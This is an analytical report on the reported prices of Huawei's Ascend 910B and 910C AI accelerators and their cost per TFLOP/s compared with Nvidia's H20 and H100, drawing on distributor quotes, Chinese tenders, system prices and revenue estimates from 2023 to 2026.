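# Reported prices of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI chips, and their cost per FLOP against Nvidia's H20 and H100

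## The four chips and what a reported price can refer to

The Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei designs the Ascend 910B and 910C, two AI accelerators. Accelerators are processors for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. In China, both chips compete with the H20, which the American company Nvidia designed for that market. Analysts also compare them with Nvidia's H100, which the United States barred from sale in China in 2022. Calculating how much computing power a buyer gets for the money requires each chip's price and speed. Technical documents give the speeds, with some disagreement, but Huawei does not publish prices for its chips.

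The company is otherwise fairly open about its hardware. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page, which now shows a newer machine, lists the memory, power draw and weight (251 kg), but for the price it links to an enquiry form. Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, gave chip specifications as far ahead as 2028 but no prices. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the newer Ascend 950DT and assumed about $20,000. The figures in circulation therefore come from anonymous buyers and distributors, and from tenders and order totals. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*, for instance, relays a Reuters report in which unnamed people in the distribution network put the 910B at 120,000 yuan.

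### Export controls and the market they made

In 2022 the US government blocked sales to China of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with cut-down versions, the H800 and A800, according to The Decoder. About a year later, on 17 October 2023, the US restricted those too, according to Fierce Electronics. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described it as right at the limits for peak performance and for performance density, which is computing speed relative to silicon area.

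In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well, which froze Chinese orders. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences and resume sales, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). In December Washington approved exports of the H200, which is closely related to the H100, with a 25% surcharge (TechInsights, *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China*, 2025).

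Because of this history, a legitimate H100 price comes from outside China, and an H100 price from inside the country probably comes from the grey market. H20 quotes from January and May 2025 reflect different market conditions. The 910B sold in modest numbers to customers who could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so its price reflects scarcity as well as speed. Blablová and Rahman cite reported production of 200,000 units in 2024, against roughly one million Nvidia processors legally delivered to China that year.

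### Peak rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. One TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second. Chipmakers state a peak rate, which is the fastest the circuits could run if data always arrived in time. The peak depends on the number format, and most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Some chips can also skip zeros in the data, which doubles the nominal rate again. This mode is called sparsity, and a rate without it is called "dense". All rates here are dense 16-bit peaks unless stated otherwise.

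Mixing these conventions can double a ratio. TechInsights credited the H200 with 13 times the compute of the H20 by comparing 3,958 TFLOP/s with 296. Both figures are 8-bit rates, but only the H200's includes sparsity. Without sparsity, the H200 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s and the ratio drops to 6.7.

A chip's "cost per FLOP" usually means its purchase price divided by its peak rate, in dollars per TFLOP/s. A hypothetical card that sells for $10,000 and peaks at 200 TFLOP/s costs $50 per TFLOP/s. Blablová and Rahman tabulate the inverse, in GFLOP/s (billions of operations per second) per dollar, so higher is better and the same card scores 20. Both figures measure the price of peak capacity. The cost of each operation the chip actually performs also depends on its working life and its utilisation, the share of the peak that a real workload achieves.

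| Card | Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 (variants: 280 to 400) | 64 (one variant: 32) | 1.6 (one variant: 0.8) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 to 800 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 |

Tom's Hardware lists the H20 at 148 TFLOP/s, with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the H100 at 990 TFLOP/s, 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix arithmetic on Ascend chips, gives 989 TFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s for the SXM version of the H100, the module that goes into eight-card servers. Nvidia also sells a slower H100 on a standard expansion card, so it is worth checking which version a quoted price covers.

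Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor, has its own column because peak rate alone understates the H20's usefulness. The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak rate but more bandwidth. When a language model writes its answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits how fast the model can write. For this reason, Patel and colleagues rated the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Dollars per TFLOP/s doesn't account for bandwidth, so it always makes the H20 look like a worse purchase for this work than it is.

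### Which 910B, and how many dies in a 910C

The Huawei rows need more care because "910B" refers to a series of chips. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) give the most detailed account of the series, based on technical documentation for the chips and for more than 20 server products. They found at least four models, the 910B1 to the 910B4, with 20 to 25 active cores. Each core is a block of circuitry with one matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and two smaller vector units. The analysts suspect that manufacturing yields or scarce factory capacity limited the number of active cores.

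CSET's formula calculates a chip's peak rate in TFLOP/s by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed in gigahertz, then dividing by 1,000. It gives 376 TFLOP/s for 24 cores at 1.8 GHz, the figure Blablová and Rahman use, and 313 for 20 cores at the same clock speed. The slowest model, the 910B4, has a documented peak of 280 TFLOP/s, and the fastest reaches about 400. So if two buyers paid the same price for "a 910B", one could have paid about 43% more per TFLOP/s than the other.

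The chips also differ in memory. CSET found 64 GB at 1.6 TB/s in the first three models and 32 GB at 0.8 TB/s in the 910B4. Blablová and Rahman pair 32 GB with 1.6 TB/s, which matches none of the four. The better figure for the 376 TFLOP/s chip is 64 GB.

Sources give different throughput figures even for the same chip because they count different parts of it. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a 20-core 910B at 294.9 TFLOP/s, while CSET puts it at 313. The lower figure counts only the matrix units. The higher one, by about 6%, also includes the vector units, which Huawei itself began counting with this generation. Nvidia's 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 covers only matrix units, so comparing it with the usual 376 for the 910B always slightly favours Huawei, though the error is small next to the uncertainty in the prices.

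The 910B is also easy to confuse with older chips that have nearly the same name. Huawei's first generation, from 2019, included the Ascend 910 B, with a space, and the 910 B Pro. Both were made in Taiwan, and CSET found them in the documentation of servers that Chinese state-backed computing centres had installed. An early tender that mentions a "910 B" may therefore refer to an older chip.

The 910C consists of two pieces of silicon of the 910B type, called dies, in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei engineers, describes two identical dies with 24 matrix cores each. It calls the chip just "Ascend 910", but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the same two-die design under the name 910C. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated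 that 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would yield 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which adds up only if each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two. CSET had earlier seen a core count of 24 in the 910C's documentation and concluded that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of a 910B. According to Zuo and colleagues' account, however, there are 24 cores per die, and so 48 per card.

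Memory doubles along with the dies, to 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s per card; both figures appear in *SMC-AI* (2026), a study that ran atomic simulations on such cards. The peak rate is less settled. Three routes lead to it:

- Zuo and colleagues report 6,688 tokens (word fragments) per second per card and 4.45 per TFLOP/s, which implies a peak of about 1,503. The same division on their H100 row gives 1,977, the H100's 8-bit rate, so the 1,503 must be an 8-bit rate too. Half of it is 752.
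- Xue and colleagues list 378.9 TFLOP/s per die for a version with 25 cores, or 758 per card. They again leave out the vector units, which would lift it to about 805.
- Xu gave the full system of 384 cards up to 300,000 TFLOP/s, or 781 per card, though 300,000 looks like a rounded number. Patel and colleagues confirm that it is a dense 16-bit rate.

Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)*, a weaker source than any of these, gives a flat 800. The most likely explanation for the spread is that the sources use different core counts and counting rules. Since 800 is only 6% above 752, the choice between them will rarely matter.

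### Checks to make on a price

Interpreting a reported price first requires knowing what the buyer got. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* lists mostly servers and clusters and few single cards, so most real transactions are for machines. A server price covers the accelerators, host processors, ordinary memory, storage, networking, chassis and the seller's margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a card costs 100,000 yuan and everything else in an eight-card server costs 280,000. The server then costs 1,080,000 yuan, or 135,000 per card. Treating that figure as the price of a card would overstate it by 35%.

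The price of everything in a server besides the accelerators varies a good deal. Servermall, a European reseller, lists two servers with eight 910Bs each on its *Huawei Atlas 800I A3 8NVMe+2SFF* page, one at €230,358 and the other at €378,140 before tax. The more expensive one costs 64% more for the same number of accelerators. Part of the gap may come from different 910B variants, since the page gives only the family name. European resale prices are a poor guide to what a Chinese buyer pays, but these two show that "a server with eight 910Bs" can refer to products with very different prices.

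The price of a whole system covers even more hardware besides the chips. A CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked 910C cards, also contains 192 host processors and fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in its network. Dividing the system's reported price by 384 therefore gives an implied price, which no seller quoted, for a card plus its share of the other hardware.

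When a card's price is calculated from the price of a whole machine, the number of cards needs checking too. In Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* manual, each die counts as a processor, so a machine with eight 910C cards has 16 "Ascend AI Processors", and dividing by 16 would give half the price of a card. Not every machine has eight cards, and the simulations in *SMC-AI* ran on machines with four.

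Reported prices also differ in kind. A distributor's quote is an asking price, and the buyer may have paid less, or more in a shortage. TechPowerUp, again relaying Reuters, mentions some distributors who advertised the H20 at a significant markup. A contract price in a tender is more reliable because a buyer agreed to pay it, but it may also cover installation, software or years of maintenance. An order value is a total, often rounded, and gives a price per card only if the number of cards is also public. Analysts' tables can mix several kinds of figure. Blablová and Rahman, for example, use release prices where they exist and estimates from public sources otherwise.

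The date of a reported price matters because prices change, especially when export rules do, and so do exchange rates. TechPowerUp's article gives the 910B's price of 120,000 yuan as about $16,900, at roughly 7.1 yuan to the dollar, while Blablová and Rahman's gives it as about $16,000, at roughly 7.5. The dollar figures differ by nearly 6% even though the yuan price is the same. The safest approach is to keep the original currency as long as possible and convert once, at the rate for the date of the quote.

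Order size is harder to correct for, because reports seldom mention how many cards a quote was for. An internet company ordering tens of thousands of cards can bargain for a lower price than a university buying one server, so a quote for a few cards is best treated as a rough upper limit on what the largest customers pay.

Finally, a reported price may or may not include tax. Servermall lists its 21% value-added tax separately from the prices above, but news reports usually give a price without that breakdown. If the invented server price of 1,080,000 yuan excluded a 10% tax, the buyer would pay 1,188,000 yuan, or 148,500 yuan for each of the eight cards, nearly 50% more than the price of the card itself. A price may also include an export levy. TechInsights expects that Nvidia could raise its prices enough to pass the 25% surcharge on the H200 on to Chinese customers, in which case the chip's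 price in China would include a payment to the US government.

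## Ascend 910B and H20: from distributor quotes and tenders to a price per card

Most estimates of the 910B's price go back to two Reuters reports from 2024, in which anonymous sources put a card at about 120,000 yuan. An August 2023 order by Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, implies a price more than twice as high. The H20's price is better documented, because several reports from different dates give prices within a fairly narrow range.

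### Quotes from August 2023 to May 2025

The Hans India's *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia* (2023), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the deal. One said that Baidu had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips for 200 servers. The other put the order's total value at about 450 million yuan ($61.83 million). Dividing the value by the number of chips gives about 281,250 yuan ($38,600) per chip, a price neither person quoted.

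Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in early 2024. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s New AI Chip for China Priced Close to Huawei Alternative*, which carries a Reuters report from that February, cites two sources who said Nvidia was charging its Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 per H20. One source said some distributors were advertising the card at about 110,000 yuan ($15,320), 28% above the bottom of Nvidia's range but only 2% above the top. Two sources put the 910B at around 120,000 yuan, or $16,700 at the same exchange rate.

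Pan's South China Morning Post article from the same month, *Nvidia’s new H20 chip, tailored for China, set to go head-to-head*, gave the same range of $12,000 to $15,000. This is weak confirmation because both reporters may have spoken to the same people. Pan also reported that a distributor in Shandong province priced a Huawei server with 910B chips at around 1.36 million yuan in January. The article doesn't state how many cards the server held. If it held eight, the price was about 170,000 yuan per card, including the rest of the server. Both Pan and Reuters reported about 1.4 million yuan for an eight-card H20 server.

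The South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s AI chip capabilities under intense scrutiny* reported a higher server price at about the same time. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said a server with eight 910B cards cost around 1.5 million yuan ($208,395), roughly the black-market asking price for a server with Nvidia's older A100.

The most complete set of figures was published in May by Reuters in *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say* (Potkin, 2024), which cites three supply chain sources and gives card and server prices for both chips at the same date. Server distributors were selling the H20 at around 100,000 yuan per card and 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan per eight-card server. They were asking more than 120,000 yuan per card for the 910B, and its servers started at 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan. The sources said prices depended on order size. The South China Morning Post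 ran the same report as *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024), converting the H20 card price to $13,805.

The last H20 price was reported in May 2025, after the US restricted the chip in April. Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* cited two sources who said the H20 had sold for $10,000 to $12,000. If this was Nvidia's own price to distributors, it was 17% to 20% below the February 2024 figure of $12,000 to $15,000. If it was a distributor's price, it was 13% to 28% below the May 2024 figure of $13,805.

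The table converts each quote to a price per card. Dollar figures use the exchange rate in the source report, or about 7.2 yuan to the dollar if the report gave none.

| Date | What the seller or source priced | Yuan per card | Dollars per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 910B, Baidu order, contents unclear | 281,250 | 38,600 |
| January 2024 | 910B server, if it held eight cards | 170,000 | 23,800 |
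| Early 2024 | 910B eight-card server | 187,500 | 26,000 |
| February 2024 | 910B card | about 120,000 | 16,700 |
| February 2024 | H20 card, Nvidia to distributors | 86,000–108,000 | 12,000–15,000 |
| February 2024 | H20 card, distributor's advertised price | about 110,000 | 15,300 |
| February 2024 | H20 eight-card server | 175,000 | 24,500 |
| May 2024 | 910B card | above 120,000 | above 16,600 |
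| May 2024 | 910B eight-card server | 162,500–187,500 | 22,400–25,900 |
| May 2024 | H20 card | about 100,000 | 13,800 |
| May 2024 | H20 eight-card server | 137,500–162,500 | 19,000–22,400 |
| Before April 2025 | H20 card | 72,000–86,000 | 10,000–12,000 |

Epoch AI reached similar figures for the H20 when it estimated Nvidia's chip sales. It assumed a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, with central values of about $12,200 and $11,400. Its evidence includes the February 2024 Reuters report and analyst estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and earned over $12 billion from them, or just over $12,000 each. The analyst estimates are a good independent check only if revenue was estimated separately, rather than by multiplying shipments by an assumed price.

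These reports include no comparable later quote for the 910B, but rents suggest that its value has fallen a lot since 2024. According to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026), one operator in the Yangtze River Delta was asking 13,500 yuan a month in July 2026 for an eight-card server with the 910B2 variant. At that rate, a buyer who had paid 1.3 million yuan would need eight years of rent to recover the purchase price, before electricity costs.

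### What a server quote leaves for the rest of the machine

Potkin reported card and server prices together, so subtracting the cards from the server price gives the amount left for everything else. Eight 910B cards at 120,000 yuan each cost 960,000 yuan, which leaves 340,000 to 540,000 yuan of a server price of 1.3 to 1.5 million. Eight H20 cards at 100,000 yuan each cost 800,000 yuan, which leaves 300,000 to 500,000 yuan of a server price of 1.1 to 1.3 million.

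The 910B remainder is a maximum because the sources put the card above 120,000 yuan. At 130,000 yuan per card, it would fall to between 260,000 and 460,000 yuan.

That money has to cover the seller's margin and the other hardware, which in SMM's rental quote includes four of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 host processors and a terabyte of memory. A distributor may also charge less for a card inside a server than for one sold separately, in which case the other parts cost more than the subtraction suggests.

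Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-card H100 server, including networking components, sells for about 38% more than its eight processors. In Potkin's quotes, the server premium over the cards is 35% to 56% for the 910B and 38% to 63% for the H20. The comparison is rough, but the premiums in Potkin's quotes start at about the same level as the H100's and go higher, as one would expect if the other parts cost a similar amount and the cards cost less.

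A reader who has only a server price can estimate the card price in two ways. The first is to divide the server price by eight and then by 1.38. For a 910B server at 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan, this gives 118,000 to 136,000 yuan per card, close to distributors' asking prices. The second is to subtract a fixed amount for the rest of the machine and then divide by eight. That amount is about $75,000 in the H100 estimate, and subtracting it from the price of the same 910B servers gives 95,000 to 120,000 yuan per card. The two results differ by about 20,000 yuan, as much as the price gap between the 910B and the H20 in May 2024.

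### Why Baidu's figure is so high

Baidu's 281,250 yuan per chip is 2.3 times the later card price. The simplest explanation is that the order included complete servers. Reuters wrote that the chips were "for 200 servers", which could mean that Huawei supplied the machines or that Baidu planned to install the chips in its own. Tom's Hardware's *China Giant Baidu Selects Huawei's AI Processors to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* describes the purchase as 200 servers, but its source is the same Reuters story, so it isn't independent evidence.

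If Huawei did supply the servers, Baidu paid 2.25 million yuan for each, which should be compared with the 1.3 to 1.5 million that distributors were asking in May 2024. Server parts other than the cards would then account for 42,500 to 67,500 yuan of the 161,250 yuan difference per card, or between a quarter and two-fifths. That leaves 750,000 to 950,000 yuan per server unexplained.

Scarcity may have raised Baidu's price, as the 910B was new and Huawei was making few of them, but it doesn't explain the large premium well. Baidu ordered in August 2023, when buyers had more alternatives because Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 in China. The US banned both in October, which should have pushed up the price of Huawei's chip. Yet by January the Shandong distributor was asking 1.36 million yuan for a server, 40% less than Baidu's implied price. Supply hadn't become plentiful by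 then, as a distributor told the South China Morning Post in early 2024 that it was "really tight at the moment".

A comparison with Nvidia's prices also raises doubt about the Baidu figure. Servers with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan when they came out in early 2023, according to Asia Financial. Baidu would have paid 12% more for servers with a chip that, according to Reuters, was still seen as far inferior to Nvidia's. A company might accept such a price to secure a second supplier, and one of the people who described the order said that Baidu was preparing for a future in which it could no longer buy from Nvidia. But a large customer would normally pay less than a distributor's list price, even for a first order of only 1,600 chips.

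The order may have also included network switches, storage, software or engineering support. Baidu and Huawei announced in August 2023 that they would make Baidu's Ernie language model work better with Ascend chips, and the contract could have included some of that work. No report lists the order's contents, so this explanation is plausible but unsupported. The chip count and the total value also came from different people, and the person who gave the total may have been describing a wider deal.

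The evidence is enough to reject 281,250 yuan as the price of a bare 910B card, but not to show how much of the excess comes from each of these causes. Removing the 38% server premium still leaves about 204,000 yuan, 70% above the 2024 quotes. The 281,250 yuan figure is best left out of an estimate for 2024 and treated as a ceiling for 2023.

### Why the H20 sold for less than the 910B

By May 2024, Nvidia's H20 was cheaper than Huawei's Ascend 910B, even though Nvidia had the stronger brand and better software. Two of Potkin's three sources said the H20 was selling in some cases at a discount of over 10%, and the card prices in the same report imply a discount of about 17%. H20 servers were also cheaper, by about 200,000 yuan, or 25,000 yuan per card.

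In February, distributors were already selling the H20 card for about 8% less than the 910B, but an H20 server, at 1.4 million yuan, cost slightly more than the Shandong distributor's 910B server. Over the next three months, the price of the H20 card fell by about 9% and that of the H20 server by 7% to 21%, while the 910B card's price held steady.

Abundant supply is the explanation with the most direct evidence. All three of Potkin's sources said H20s were abundant on the market, which Potkin took as a sign of weak demand. The chip had become widely available in April, and customers could get it in little over a month.

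Government policy also helped Huawei. Beijing had told companies to choose domestic chips, Potkin reported, but according to two of the sources the pressure had lately let up. In government procurement data for the previous six months, Reuters found five state or state-affiliated buyers that had expressed interest in the H20, and more than a dozen for the 910B. Reuters cautioned that the data were not exhaustive and might not reflect all demand.

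The count also shows only how many buyers were interested, not how many cards they bought. State buyers are also the most exposed to a directive from Beijing. Private companies behaved differently. Two of Potkin's sources said that Alibaba alone had ordered over 30,000 H20s. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) likewise describes the H20 as more popular with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent than with the state-backed telecom companies.

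Buyers also had a technical reason to pay more for the 910B, because its peak rate is more than twice the H20's. But one of the sources in the February report pointed out that the H20 was better at exchanging data with other chips, which makes it more competitive in large systems. It is impossible to tell from a handful of quotes how much each of these factors contributed to the price gap.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research group SemiAnalysis, told Potkin that the H20 cost more to make than an H100 because it has more memory, but sold for half as much. He called this "a dramatic decrease in margin" and said Nvidia had to compete with Huawei on price. By his account, Nvidia set the H20's price by what Chinese customers would pay for a restricted chip, so an estimate based on production cost would have been far too high.

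### What Chinese tenders add

A public tender reveals a price per card only if the notice identifies the chip and gives both a quantity and a price. The large tenders described below, from China's three state-backed telecom operators, each lack at least one of these details, so they provide no usable price for the 910B or 910C.

Some reports on tenders identify Huawei's chips but leave out the quantity. China Mobile's 2025–26 tender for AI inference machines had packages reserved for the ecosystem around CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) puts two of these packages at about 3.4 billion yuan with tax, but doesn't give the number of servers. Its rough estimates for the three winners it names add up to only 2.1 billion yuan, so even the total needs checking.

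China Telecom's 2024–25 server tender has a similar gap. The supplier Shenzhou Kuntai bid 2.29 billion yuan, including tax, for one package. The company qualified in two packages with four products, including training and inference servers that combine Kunpeng and Ascend processors. It published the estimated size of the whole tender, 156,000 servers, but not the number of servers in the 2.29 billion yuan package.

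Only one contract names a specific model, and it is a later one for the 910C. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026) reports that China Mobile's Guangdong branch won the $22 million contract to build a platform with 910C cards, storage and 160 exaFLOPS of performance at 16-bit precision. It doesn't give the number of cards, and the stated performance doesn't yield a reliable estimate. At 800 TFLOP/s per card, 160 exaFLOPS would take 200,000 cards at an absurdly low 775 yuan each. The figure may be a misprint for 160 petaFLOPS, a thousand times less, in which case the platform would need only 200 cards at 775,000 yuan each, including an unknown amount of storage.

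Other tenders give quantities and prices but don't name the chip. *联通开展 AI 服务器采购，运营商加大算力投资* (Ma and Yuan, 2024), a note for the brokerage Guosen Securities, tabulates the results of China Telecom's 2023 purchase. One package was for 1,048 air-cooled servers, each with four Kunpeng 920 processors and at least eight accelerators rated at 280 TFLOP/s or more. Zhitong Finance, relaying a report by Tianfeng Securities, lists bids of 1.300 to 1.309 billion yuan for this package, or about 1.24 million yuan per server. Bids for another 929 servers, with liquid cooling and the same minimum specification, were about 1.59 million yuan per server.

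China Telecom may have bought either the 910B or the older Ascend 910, since both meet the specification. The Chinese brokerage report *昇腾万里，力算未来* (2023) rates the older chip at 320 TFLOP/s and a training card based on it at 280, and describes a server that pairs it with the Kunpeng 920. The prices are close to what distributors were asking for the 910B a few months later. If they are 910B prices, the Baidu order, at 2.25 million yuan per server, looks even more unusual for its time.

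China Mobile's and China Unicom's purchases show how far off such a guess could be. Ma and Yuan's table lists 1,250 servers bought by China Mobile for 2.474 billion yuan in early 2024, or 1.98 million per server. Chen and Liu (2024), in *中移动公布 191亿 AI服务器大单，高度重视 AI算力投资机会*, reported a larger China Mobile order that May, for 7,994 servers with supporting products at 19.104 billion yuan before tax, or 2.39 million per server. They noted that the unit price was higher than the market had expected. For China Unicom they gave an average winning bid of 2.046 billion yuan, or only 0.82 million per server if it covers all 2,503 servers and the 688 network switches in the tender. Because the per-server prices vary threefold and no chip is named, they could support very different card prices.

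Smaller government contracts are a more promising source for a price per card. The procurement data that Reuters checked in 2024 included more than a dozen state-linked buyers that had named the 910B as a chip they were interested in, and an award notice from one of them might list the number of cards and the price.

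## Ascend 910C and H100: prices inferred from orders, systems and revenue

Most estimates of the 910C's price in 2024 and 2025 divide a larger sum, such as an order, a system price or Huawei's revenue, by a number of cards. These estimates range from about $10,000 to $30,000. Direct quotes appeared in September 2026, when Reuters cited sources who put a 910C board at about 90,000 yuan at the start of that year, less than distributors had asked for the older 910B in 2024. Many prices have been published for the H100, but they range from $20,000 to $44,000 because they refer to different things.

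### The order talks of August 2024

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that Huawei was discussing 910C orders with Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the story, *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs*, the preliminary talks were for more than 70,000 chips worth around $2 billion. That is about $28,600 (205,000 yuan) per chip, or 1.7 times the price of a 910B at the time.

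Nobody had paid this price yet. Customers were still testing samples, Huawei hoped to start shipping in October, and the final quantities were not settled. The $28,600 figure is also rough, because "more than 70,000" chips is only a minimum. If the $2 billion bought 80,000 chips, each would cost $25,000. The total may also have covered servers, as Baidu's 910B order probably did. An H100 server costs 38% more than its cards, and the same premium here would leave about $20,700 per card. The $28,600 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what Huawei expected to charge before it had delivered the chip in volume.

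### The price of a CloudMatrix 384

The most widely repeated price for a CloudMatrix 384 is $8 million, or about $20,800 for each of its 384 cards. Another circulating price, $8.2 million, works out to about $21,400 per card. TrendForce's *Huawei to Unveil CloudMatrix 384* took the $8 million figure from the hardware site Igor's Lab, which credited the Financial Times.

The Financial Times report on the system dates from 30 April 2025 and relied on anonymous people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's summary from the same day, *Huawei delivers advanced AI chip cluster to China clients after Nvidia curbs* (2025), covers the system's performance, power use and first deliveries but not its price. The Financial Times is therefore the likely origin of the figure, but it is worth checking the original article before citing the figure because details can change in retelling. According to Investing.com,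 Huawei sold more than ten systems, while TrendForce reported that ten major Chinese firms had adopted the system.

Most other technical descriptions of the system draw on the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues, but its cost analysis is available only to paying subscribers. The free part lists the hardware without a price, so it can't be used to check the reported figures.

The $20,800 also covers each card's share of the system's host processors, optics and switches. If that other hardware adds 38% to the price of the cards, as it does in an H100 server, each card costs $15,100, or about 110,000 yuan at the exchange rate of the time. The real percentage is probably higher, since Huawei had to link cards across 16 racks with optical connections, while an H100 server links eight cards inside one box. At 60%, each card would cost about $13,000, or 95,000 yuan. No public breakdown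 shows which percentage is right.

### Dividing Huawei's revenue by its shipments

None of these reports gives a yuan price for a single 910C in 2025, but a price for that year can also be estimated from revenue. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, published around 1 May 2026, put Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and forecast about $12 billion for 2026, based on orders already received. Arámburo, who covered the story for Reuters, noted that the agency could not immediately verify it.

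Dividing $7.5 billion by the number of cards requires a shipment figure, and published estimates differ. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated 805,000 Ascend cards for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimated about 800,000, including 600,000 910Cs, and also cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of an even split of 350,000 each. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, report that Huawei's plans in early 2025 were for a much lower total, with 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs.

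The simple average mixes the two chips. The last column of the table separates them, on the assumption that a 910B, which has half the silicon and half the memory of a 910C, brought in half as much revenue.

| Shipment figure for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Revenue per card | Revenue per 910C, if a 910B earned half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 plans (Tsai and Li) | 300,000 | 100,000 | $18,800 | $30,000 |
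| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | $10,700 | $14,300 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | $9,400 | $10,700 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | $9,300 | $10,300 |

The three larger shipment estimates give $10,300 to $14,300 per 910C, or 74,000 to 103,000 yuan. The plans from early 2025 give a price close to the one from the 2024 order talks, but they are weak evidence of how many chips Huawei shipped. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends would raise the average to an implausible $37,500. Epoch AI suspects that this figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

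These results could be too high or too low. If the $7.5 billion includes servers and networking, Huawei earned less per card. If Huawei kept some cards for its own cloud business without booking a sale, it earned more on each card it sold. Revenue also leaves out the distributor's margin, so a customer who bought through a distributor would have paid more than Huawei received.

### The 2026 quotes and the memory shortage

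By September 2026, the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, according to two of Reuters' sources. In dollars, it rose from about $12,900 to $16,400 at the exchange rates of those dates. The newer Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a user's request, went from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan over the same period. Huawei had also raised its indicated price for the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, to above 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier.

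The 950PR prices fit the revenue forecast reasonably well. ifeng's *有钱也买不到？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives a 2026 shipment target of 750,000 for that chip. At 60,000 yuan each, those cards would bring in about $6.5 billion, just over half of the forecast $12 billion. The Financial Times' sources said that most of the year's orders were for the 950PR.

Reuters' sources blamed high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor. The United States tightened controls on exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since relied more on the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. A worldwide HBM shortage has made matters worse.

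A year earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had calculated that China had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected the foreign supply to run out by the end of 2025. Samsung alone had shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. They forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a report that CXMT has begun making HBM3E, a more advanced type, on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027.

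Other reports from August 2026 point to a shortage of finished cards. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that none were left, and ifeng described resale premiums of more than 30%. A 30% premium on 90,000 yuan gives 117,000 yuan, close to Reuters' figure, but prices are stated carelessly in the ifeng commentary, which puts the 950PR at about a quarter of the H20's price in one paragraph and at less than half in another.

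### What a 910C costs to make

The best-known evidence on production cost is about yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Tsai and Li cite press reports from September 2024 that put the 910C's yield at 20%, compared with 50% for the 910B. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40% and that the Ascend production line had become profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for 60%.

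A wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work, so doubling the yield from 20% to 40% halves the silicon cost of each good chip, and reaching 60% would cut it by another third. The account gives neither a cost nor a selling price, so it shows only that Huawei was earning more than it spent on production, not how much more.

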